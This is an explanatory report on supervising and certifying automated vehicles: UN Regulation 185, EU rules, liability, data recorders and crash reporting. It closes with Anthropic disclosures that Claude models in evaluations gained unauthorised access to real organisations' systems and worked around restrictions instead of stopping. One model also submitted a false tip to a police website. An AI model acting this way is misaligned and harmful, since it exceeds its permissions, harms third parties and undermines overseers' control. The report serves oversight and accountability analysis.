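The condition about rare errors is the hardest to meet and the easiest to leave out. People who see a mistake every few minutes stay alert, so a short test full of planted mistakes will overstate how well they catch rare ones. The test also needs enough participants to show whether the pass mark has been met. If 95 of 100 drivers succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 89%.

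An assessor should repeat the test after each improvement to the software, because better software can make people worse at supervising it. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 90% of these errors, which leaves one uncaught error per 100,000 miles. If an update halves the errors but the drivers relax and catch only 80%, there is still one uncaught error per 100,000 miles.

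The British rules on transition demands already come close to such a criterion. Ministers must aim to ensure that anyone who may legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over, and that the car drives safely in the meantime. The car must give another alert when the time is up and cope if nobody responds. An assessor could test each of these points, though the Act doesn't fix how many seconds the person has to take over. The requirement to cope without a response matters most, since it means that a crash needn't follow if the person in charge is asleep.

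### Human judgment over weapons

The US military's rule is much looser. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, calls for weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. American officials have argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is plausible for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where a person would be too slow, but it gives an assessor nothing to measure.

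Other parts of the 2023 directive are more concrete. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and a weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Testers could check both requirements on a range. The directive is departmental policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

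### Software under the EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, settles an old dispute by classing software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a robot, as a download or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

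Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. Proving this could be nearly impossible for a learned pedestrian detector, so courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

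A maker also remains liable for what it controls after the sale. If an update makes a delivery robot dangerous, or the maker fails to supply a security update that safety requires, it can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The maker does have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not the unfair refusal of a loan by a bank's software.

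### For and against strict liability

The main argument for making manufacturers pay regardless of fault is that they can do most to prevent the harm, since neither passengers nor pedestrians can inspect a neural network. The economist Steven Shavell added in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company that pays only when it is careless has no reason to consider how much it uses a dangerous product, as long as it uses it carefully. A company that pays for every injury has to consider whether each extra robot on the pavement is worth the expected harm.

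Opponents answer that strict liability could slow the adoption of products that save lives. Human drivers generally pay only when they are at fault. If robotaxi companies had to pay for every crash, they would bear costs that more dangerous human drivers avoid, and higher fares would push some passengers back into their own cars. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), also doubt that lawsuits add much for widely sold products. They argue that regulators and bad publicity already push makers towards safety, and that each dollar that reaches a victim costs roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

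The force of the first objection depends on how much companies would have to pay. As a rough guide, Waymo recorded 183 crashes with a reported injury in 271.3 million miles. If each cost the company $100,000 on average, an invented figure, paying for all of them would add about 7 cents per mile, and many of those crashes were other people's fault. A company with five times the crash rate would pay about 34 cents per mile. That is a burden, but it would fall most heavily on the companies whose cars injure the most people.

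A harder problem is that strict liability settles who pays but can leave the other two questions unanswered. Uber's settlement compensated Herzberg's family but didn't require anyone to explain why the company had removed the second operator. A rich company might treat such payments as a running cost. The British combination looks better because the insurer pays the victim quickly and a named company has to answer to the regulator. But it depends on ministers using their powers against companies they also hope to attract.

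## Approving driverless vehicles under the 2026 UN rules

Under Britain's law, a named company answers for each self-driving car, but someone must still examine the car before it goes on sale. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles, voted for two texts on how to do so, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They cover Levels 3 to 5, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. Both rely mainly on an audit of the company and on a safety case. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs,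 a website that catalogues UN vehicle rules.

### Legal status

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, around the end of January 2027, and no authority can grant an approval under it before then. A party that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation, isn't bound by it. Enough objections to block it seem unlikely, since the EU and Britain, both parties, congratulated the drafters in March.

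Regulation 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China. It does not create a certificate or mutual recognition. Countries that vote for a regulation under this agreement agree to put it through their own rule-making process, and it has no legal force there until that process ends. Canada, for example, must first write it into domestic regulation, as Bennett Jones points out. China is basing its national rule on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

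### From application to certificate

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi in a hilly, rainy port city. Much of the detail below comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU countries can already approve fully automated vehicles and which has the same main elements as the UN texts.

The company first describes the operational design domain. The EU regulation lists conditions the car must recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. The car must also anticipate leaving the domain and come to a safe stop when it reaches the edge. If the company writes that its robotaxi works in "moderate rain", the assessor should ask how the car will detect that the rain is no longer moderate. A limit in millimetres per hour, and a sensor that can measure it, would answer that question.

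The company then derives its test scenarios from this description, so anything missing from it may also be missing from the tests. The EU's examples include a braking lorry and a shopping trolley in the lane. Definitions also affect what is tested. When the non-profit Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that the UN texts count animals as road users, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

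Next, auditors examine the company's safety management system, which must cover the product's whole life. They look at its safety policy, who is in charge of safety, and how the company trains staff and manages risks. Uber's test division would have failed this audit, because it had no safety department at the time of the Tempe crash.

Whether an audit would catch subtler failings depends on how closely the auditors look. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists two proposals from July 2026 that would narrow the draft guidance. One would remove the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and focus instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. The other would refer to the existence of communication channels rather than to "effective communication channels". Uber had cameras filming its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings.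 An auditor who checked only that the cameras existed would have missed this.

The company will have done most of its testing in simulation, and must show that its simulator can be trusted. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. Under the EU regulation, the company must describe the tools in its application, summarise an assessment of their credibility, state how uncertain the results are and include a simulation handbook.

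A company can check its simulator by repeating some simulated scenarios on a track. In an invented example, the simulated robotaxi stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian dummy, while the real one stops 1.1 metres short on dry tarmac and 0.3 metres short in the wet. The company could correct for the dry error by subtracting 0.4 metres from every simulated margin. The wet error suggests that the simulator models tyre grip incorrectly, so thousands of simulated wet-weather trips provide little evidence of safety until the company fixes the model. A simulator that is credible for testing brakes may still be useless for testing cameras, for example because it renders low sun badly.

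Track and road tests also check the car directly. Under the EU regulation, the approval authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation acting for it), may test any performance requirement itself. It can't repeat everything the company did, so it makes "targeted spot checks" of whether the safety argument meets the requirements and whether the company works as its documents describe. A good spot check for the port city might be a test at a steep junction in heavy rain, especially if the company tested mostly on flat ground.

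Finally, the authority decides whether the residual risk described in the safety case is acceptable. If it is, the authority issues a certificate, which the other parties applying Regulation 185 would recognise. The EU regulation explicitly keeps the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

### Judging a requirement that has no number

The central requirement in the UN texts is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a competent and careful person (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Under the draft guidance, companies may apply this standard by comparing the car with a model of a human driver or with a set of expected behaviours, or they may combine methods. No method is presumed better than another, but companies must explain their choice and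 allow for national differences.

The assessor therefore has to judge the choice of reference driver before looking at the results. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), and the reference driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 1 second, this driver stops in 20 metres and avoids the pedestrian. With 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 25.5 metres and hits the pedestrian. A robotaxi that hits the pedestrian has done worse than the first reference driver, but not clearly worse than the second. Both reaction times are defensible, so the assessor would have to ask why the company chose the slower driver and whether it did so before or after the tests.

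The rules also require that a person taking back control from the car be "suitably engaged" before the handover is complete. One criterion in the text adopted in June is whether the person is looking at an area relevant to driving. The test-track experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues showed that gaze alone is a weak test. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the person must also be in a position to reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. If this is adopted, an assessor could put ordinary drivers in the car and check whether it ever gives control to someone who is only staring ahead.

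An EU-approved car that can't continue must stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. To test this, assessors could disable a sensor at twenty points along the port city's route. At each point, they would list the places the car could have reached, have several experienced drivers rank them, and compare the ranking with where the car stopped. A car that regularly stopped across a fire station entrance would fail under any reasonable ranking. The drivers would probably disagree about some other places, and the authority would have to decide how much disagreement to allow.

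Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no stated method of assessment. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, comparing the regulation's requirements with its assessment section. Britain found requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement, and asked whether the assessment section should be aligned, simplified or removed. Removing it would tidy the text but leave assessors with less guidance.

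### The numbers in the EU regulation

The EU regulation has the same kind of general requirements but adds numerical limits for some dangerous situations. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in front of the driverless car. Let *v* be the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, *β* its maximum braking, *ρ* the delay before it brakes, and *τ* the time its brakes take to reach full force. The car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

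*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2.

The first term is the braking distance, *v*²/(2*β*), divided by the closing speed. The last term accounts for braking that builds up steadily over *τ* seconds, which has about the same effect as a delay of half that time. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets *β* at 6 metres per second squared, *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, who would fall under hard braking, *β* is 2.4 and *τ* is 0.12.

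| Closing speed | Limit for an ordinary car | Limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

At a closing speed of 30 km/h, a robotaxi must avoid hitting any vehicle that cuts in more than about 8 metres ahead, if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the distance is about 16 metres. These limits apply in all weather, so a company whose cars can't brake hard enough on ice to meet them has to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain.

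An assessor can test these limits in a day, but a car can pass without driving safely. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, such as a parked van, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by 20 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a child at 30 km/h and still pass. A careful driver would have slowed down beside the van. The regulation covers this with a general requirement for "anticipatory behaviour" around both visible and hidden pedestrians, but sets no numerical threshold for it.

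A footnote suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though companies may use other measures. By the calculation used earlier for deaths per mile, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this target would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis working 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years to drive that many hours. The target can guide a company's safety analysis before approval, but road testing can't show by then that the vehicles meet it.

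The EU caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

The parking tests place the "smallest relevant object" behind a bend, at the top of a ramp and in other difficult positions. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler might therefore be tested only with a dummy of a standing child. The authority can demand further tests, and a careful authority would include a smaller dummy in them.

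### Type approval and self-certification

| | Regulation 185 | EU regulation | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | In force | Federal equipment standards in force, guidance on automated driving under revision |
| Who checks before sale | A government authority or its technical service | The same | The manufacturer |
| How they judge the driving | Audit, safety case and tests | The same, with numerical limits for some situations | By the manufacturer's own criteria |
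| What other countries accept | The certificate, if they apply the regulation | The certificate, within the EU | Nothing automatically |

Type approval requires a company to satisfy an outside authority before it sells a vehicle, whereas American self-certification lets the company itself declare that its vehicles meet the federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. The federal standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection but not how well software drives, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls needs no federal approval of its driving. Some states, including California, require permits.

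NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It invited comments on 31 July 2026 and will accept them for a year, so a complete new version is unlikely before late 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and emergency crews. The guidance would then cover similar subjects to the UN texts, but companies would not have to follow it.

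Regulation 26 would be hard to fit into American law if the United States tried to make it binding. Federal vehicle standards must be stated in objective terms, because a manufacturer can't certify its own product against a rule whose meaning depends on an assessor's judgement. The standard "at least as good as a careful driver" is hard to state objectively. The international carmakers' association nevertheless told the World Forum that the two texts bridge the different certification systems. They do this for the evidence a company should prepare, so a company selling under both systems doesn't have to write two safety cases, but they leave open who reviews that evidence.

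Self-certification and type approval have both failed at times. Self-certification allowed Waymo to build up its good safety figures, but it also let Cruise put cars on the road that the company later had to withdraw. Volkswagen diesels rigged to cheat emissions tests had passed European type approval. Approval before sale seems more valuable for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, because a software fault can appear in every car at once. But its value depends on assessors who understand the software, and a small country's authority may have very few of them.

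### Driving with a single model

Older driving software uses separate parts to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a route between them. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task. Japan raised such systems with the UN drafters in an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper says they respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It also lists concerns: people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

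After the Tempe crash, investigators could work out why Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg because they could see how it had classified her at each moment. A single model needn't classify objects at all. Its log could contain only the camera images and how the car steered, which would leave investigators without that evidence.

Some requirements are also harder to verify in end-to-end models. The EU regulation forbids a car that must choose between lives from giving weight to people's personal characteristics. An inspector can search hand-written planning software for a rule that does this. With an end-to-end model, the inspector can only vary the people in simulated emergencies and check whether the car behaves differently, and might never test a combination that changes its behaviour.

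The UN rules don't permit systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, according to Bennett Jones. That doesn't rule out an end-to-end model that developers train beforehand and then freeze. However, retraining such a model to handle roundabouts better could also change how it behaves at crossings.

The Netherlands has proposed an "AI Management System", under which auditors would check how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. It is meant to avoid special tests for AI products and new approvals for each model update. This would suit companies that update often, but good processes are weak evidence that a model is safe when nobody can inspect it. It might be better to let companies update without a full new approval if they rerun a large set of driving tests each time, including some that the authority keeps secret.

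Japan hasn't yet proposed specific rules. It suggests that the drafters identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the text. Supporters of the current approach can reply that regulators should test behaviour, and that the number of models a car uses makes no difference to a pedestrian. That is a good argument for applying the same performance requirements to every design, but the same evidence may not always be enough, because an assessor who can't inspect the stages of a decision has to learn more from tests.

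### Remote help and borrowed software

The UN texts still lack settled terms for remote assistance and other remote support. Britain has proposed four categories: disabling the automated system remotely, monitoring a fleet, advising a car that continues to drive itself, and driving a car remotely. It has also suggested possible new requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote help doesn't arrive. The EU regulation already forbids remote operators from driving and requires test scenarios in which the remote link fails.

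Such a scenario should involve more than one vehicle. If the mobile network fails across the port city, one robotaxi that pulls over and waits is a nuisance, but 300 doing the same could block the main roads. Tests of one car, and any approval based on them, would not cover this risk.

Many carmakers will probably buy their driving software from another company, and Britain and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether authorities could approve it separately, as they do tyres and lights. Assessors would then avoid repeating the same audit for every car model. But braking distance depends on the vehicle as well as the software, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which company was legally responsible. Their paper suggests sharing the requirements for safety management but still validating the software in each vehicle.

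### Whether assessors will agree

The UN drafters have written a guidance document to help authorities interpret the two texts in the same way. It explains the requirements, gives examples of evidence and covers topics from simulation to the structure of a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles sent it to the World Forum's November 2026 session only as an informal paper for consideration. Adoption is planned for March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

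Even then, the guidance will add no obligations, so an authority that accepts a reference driver that is easy to match will not have broken any rule. Because other countries recognise its certificate, a company could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient, and the strictest assessor in Europe might never see the safety case. The same incentive exists for ordinary cars, but requirements such as headlamp brightness leave less to the assessor's judgement because they can be measured against a fixed limit.

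Officials have set up workshops, running until November 2028, in which authorities compare how they apply the rules. The first took place on 15 October 2026. A separate group must draft amendments by January 2029 and decide by consensus. The organisers of the workshops could send the same safety case to ten authorities and compare their decisions. This would show more about how far assessors differ than an exchange of best practices would, though some authorities might not want to take part.

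### Flexible rules or fixed pass marks

The best argument for flexible rules is that nobody can write one test for a parking system, a city robotaxi and a motorway lorry. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the UN rules as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Companies can also end up designing for a fixed test. If every car has to avoid a dummy crossing at 5 km/h, engineers will make sure it does, and may give less attention to a child running at 12 km/h.

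Fixed pass marks let outsiders check whether a vehicle meets the standard. A company knows what it has to achieve, a rival can challenge a false result, and an authority under pressure from a large employer can cite a number to justify refusing approval. To reject a safety case, the authority has to explain to engineers who know the product far better than it does why their argument, hundreds of pages long, is unconvincing. Fixed marks would also be easier to use under self-certification.

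There isn't yet enough experience to settle the dispute, because Regulation 185 isn't in force and the EU has allowed most driverless vehicles only in small numbers. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

The EU regulation suggests that regulators can use both fixed numbers and a safety case. A company that wants to depart from the EU numbers must document its own assumptions, show that they leave no unreasonable risk and support them with data from cars in service. Under Regulation 185, by contrast, each company proposes its own measure from the start. The UN drafters could adopt the EU arrangement for situations that every road vehicle meets, such as cut-ins and people crossing. They would still need the safety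 case for problems like blocked ambulances, for which there is no agreed number yet.

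## Recording, reporting and investigating failures

Approval under the UN rules depends on predictions about how a car will behave in use. An authority can check those predictions only if the car records what happened, the company hands over the record, and someone works out the cause. Aviation has had such a system for decades, and most proposals for cars and robots borrow from it.

### From aircraft to robots

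In 1954 David Warren, an Australian government scientist who had worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet jet airliner, proposed a device to record pilots' voices and instrument readings. Airliners now carry one recorder for cockpit sound and another that stores at least 25 hours of flight data, such as speed, height and the position of the controls. Their casings must survive an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, which makes it easier for crews to talk.

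The choice of what to record can limit an investigation years later. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to find its recorders, which showed that a co-pilot had kept pulling the nose up while the aircraft was stalling. French investigators suspected that the flight director, a display that suggests control movements, had encouraged him. The recorders hadn't stored what the display showed, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. They recommended that regulators require aircraft to record it.

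*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a similar device for robots, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant data on the robot's internal state. Winfield and Jirotka argued that without one it would be very hard to find out why a robot had caused an accident, or who was responsible. IEEE 7001 grades logs of this kind in its levels for investigators.

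*Robot Accident Investigation* imagines an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders around the room instead of calling for help. The paper proposes testing the black box on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The organisers would know the true cause of each accident, so they could give one team the robot's log and another only the witness statements, and compare how often each team finds the cause. Without such a comparison, the case for black boxes in robots rests mostly on their success in aircraft.

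### What a driverless car must store

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which constantly overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them after a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that it typically saves them only if the crash is severe enough to inflate an airbag. A car could therefore hit a cyclist and keep no record of it. Regulation 185 requires an additional system, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The table combines the British government's account of the draft rules, in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, with the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

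| Record | When the car saves it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | In a severe crash | Speed, acceleration, braking and airbag status |
| DSSAD time stamps | When the system starts or stops driving, a person intervenes, the car leaves its operational design domain, a fallback or emergency manoeuvre begins, or the car detects a collision | The event, its time and the car's location |
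| DSSAD time series | During a triggering event such as a collision | Sensor data, the car's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested |

The time stamps help to settle who was driving. Investigators can also compare the braking the software requested with what the car did. They should examine the brakes if the software requested full braking but the car barely slowed, and the software if it never requested braking. Chen and Hynd worked for the British government on a way to use the data to find such mismatches, including those between the car's behaviour and the claims in its safety case.

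SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends storing the 5 seconds before an event, on the grounds that no facts show a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. In the Tempe crash, however, a five-second recording would have started too late to capture Rafaela Vasquez looking down 6 seconds before the impact or Uber's software first detecting Elaine Herzberg at 5.6 seconds. Investigators would also want to see the road, and a UN working group has agreed to require images in the stored data, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

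Even a recording that covered those six seconds would reveal little about a slow failure. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for four minutes might never trigger the detailed recording, because there is no collision. But a more sensitive trigger could record too often. According to GlobalAutoRegs, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers told the drafters that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if the data have to last several months.

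### Who can read the data, and for how long

Under the UN guidance, authorised people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or on a company's servers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car's display must also give access to data on when the feature was switched on and off, but data protection rules restrict access to the exact times. This could make it harder for a British user-in-charge to prove that the car was driving itself at a particular time.

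Insurers need the same information to determine whether they are paying for a person's driving or the car's. The British government is considering requiring companies to share it with insurers and keep it for 39 months. That would cover the three years people have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. The UN guidelines set no minimum period. Investigators can lose evidence when recordings are kept too briefly, as happened after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. They got nothing from the cockpit voice recorder because it kept only two hours of sound and nobody had switched it off in time.

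Protecting recorded data from fire after a crash is another unsolved problem. A UN working group on recorders, which was due to first meet on 30 November 2026, has a proposed mandate to study whether data can survive such a fire. Sending the important data out of the car immediately would help if the transmitter still works after the crash.

### From an occurrence to the safety case

An authority can use a car's records only if it knows that something happened. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving. The British government's account lists initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports, all of which go to the approval authority. The deadlines were still being negotiated when it was written, but they are likely to be roughly similar to those in the existing EU regulation. Under that regulation,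 manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay, and they have a month to report safety problems that they need to fix. They must also report on the whole fleet every year.

The hard part of reporting failures is deciding which problems count. SAE International proposed guidance that treats a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. This is sensible, since otherwise every instance of unusual braking would be a safety defect. But usually only the manufacturer has data on frequency, so it largely decides which problems the authority hears about.

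Britain plans to reduce this dependence. Its regulator for vehicles in use could also draw on the police, road authorities, cameras, vehicle owners and complaints from the public. It expects companies to include traffic infractions, such as stopping on a pedestrian crossing, in their regular reports. Other people are likely to notice a vehicle stopped on a crossing, so the regulator could compare a month of complaints with the infractions a company reported and see what is missing.

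Reports must then lead to changes. A safety case consists of claims, and *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes attaching a safety performance indicator to each important claim to test whether its assumptions hold. For the invented delivery robot in the section on safety cases, the maker assumed that people approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second. A suitable indicator would be the share of encounters in which somebody approached faster. If the maker expected 1 in 1,000 and the robots record 1 in 50, the claim about stopping distance has less support than it had at approval, even if the robots haven't hit anyone.

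BMW monitors its Level 3 feature in a similar way. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the risk assessment treats frequent minimal risk manoeuvres as a safety concern, so a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse each one across the fleet. The paper reports that the feature is operating within expected norms, but an outsider would need to know what those norms are and who set them before giving that claim much weight.

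The UN guidance could be firmer about this last step. It links monitoring and reporting to analysis, software updates and improvement, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 to delete the word "expected" from the passage to avoid implying an obligation.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and risky driving. They are attractive because they are much more common, but it is hard to know whether they are related to crashes.

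The European Commission tested two measures, distance headway and time to collision, in an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The Commission used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that fitted recording equipment to volunteers' cars.

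The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well an indicator separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Headway had an AUC of 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision had an AUC of 0.832. This means that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, headway would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision would do so about 83% of the time.

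Headway may have done better because time to collision ignores some dangerous situations. Two cars doing 100 km/h with 5 metres between them have no time to collision, since the gap isn't closing, but if the front car brakes, the one behind will hit it.

These scores are respectable, but an indicator with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm. With an AUC of 0.88, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes might also flag about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain 100 crashes. The indicator would catch 80 of them, but it would also flag about 200,000 stretches without a crash. Only about one flag in 2,500 would be a crash, and there would be too many flags for any team to investigate them all.

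The same indicator could be very useful for comparing software versions. If an update raised the flagged share from 20% to 23%, 10,000 stretches before the update and 10,000 after would be enough to rule out chance. A large fleet could drive those in a day, whereas detecting a difference in injury crashes would take months.

However, the SHRP2 drivers were people, and a computer that reacts faster than a person can follow more closely at the same risk. A robotaxi that follows closely might therefore score badly on headway and still be safe. One that doesn't recognise wheelchairs would score well if it kept its distance. The Commission's test has to be repeated on automated vehicles, although they haven't yet had 1,402 serious crashes to test against. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to collect data in the field.

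### What Cruise left out

The robotaxi mentioned earlier that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco belonged to Cruise. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the woman, throwing her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The recording worked, and Cruise had video of the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found in its January 2024 report that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the incident. Staff intended to play the full video in those meetings rather than describe the dragging. Connection problems interfered with playback in some meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, didn't mention it either, and journalists saw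 a clip that ended before the dragging began.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

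Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but didn't find that its leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Even on this charitable account, what regulators learned depended on an internet connection and on whether someone chose to speak. A better rule would require the company to send the complete recording, not a summary, within, say, 24 hours of any collision with a person. An authority could test this by asking for the full record of a harmless event from the previous week and timing the reply.

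### The American reporting order

Cruise's written report was due under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which is still the main source of American data on such crashes. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and amended it later that year, in 2023 and in 2025. Companies must report a crash if it caused certain kinds of injury or property damage and an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window prevents companies from leaving out a crash because the software handed control to a person just before the impact. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and removed the requirement to report some less serious crashes involving Level 2 systems.

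The order alerts the regulator to crashes effectively, but its data are a poor basis for ranking companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives three reasons: early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. The last problem makes diligent companies look worse, because a company whose cars transmit data constantly will learn of almost every scrape, while one that relies on customers to call will appear to have fewer crashes.

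The largest problem is that the order collects crash counts but not mileage. If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but one-fifth the crash rate. Because Waymo publishes its mileage, outsiders could calculate a rate for its cars but not for Cruise's.

### Claude on real websites

Software that acts on the internet can leave a much fuller record than a car, because everything it reads and types is already text or images on a computer. Two disclosures by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that such a record is of little use if nobody reviews it.

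In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving outside partners' systems and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its past transcripts, and according to Axios the review covered more than 141,000 records.

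Spot checks would almost certainly have missed the three incidents. If each appeared in a single record, a reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access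 for all its internal evaluations.

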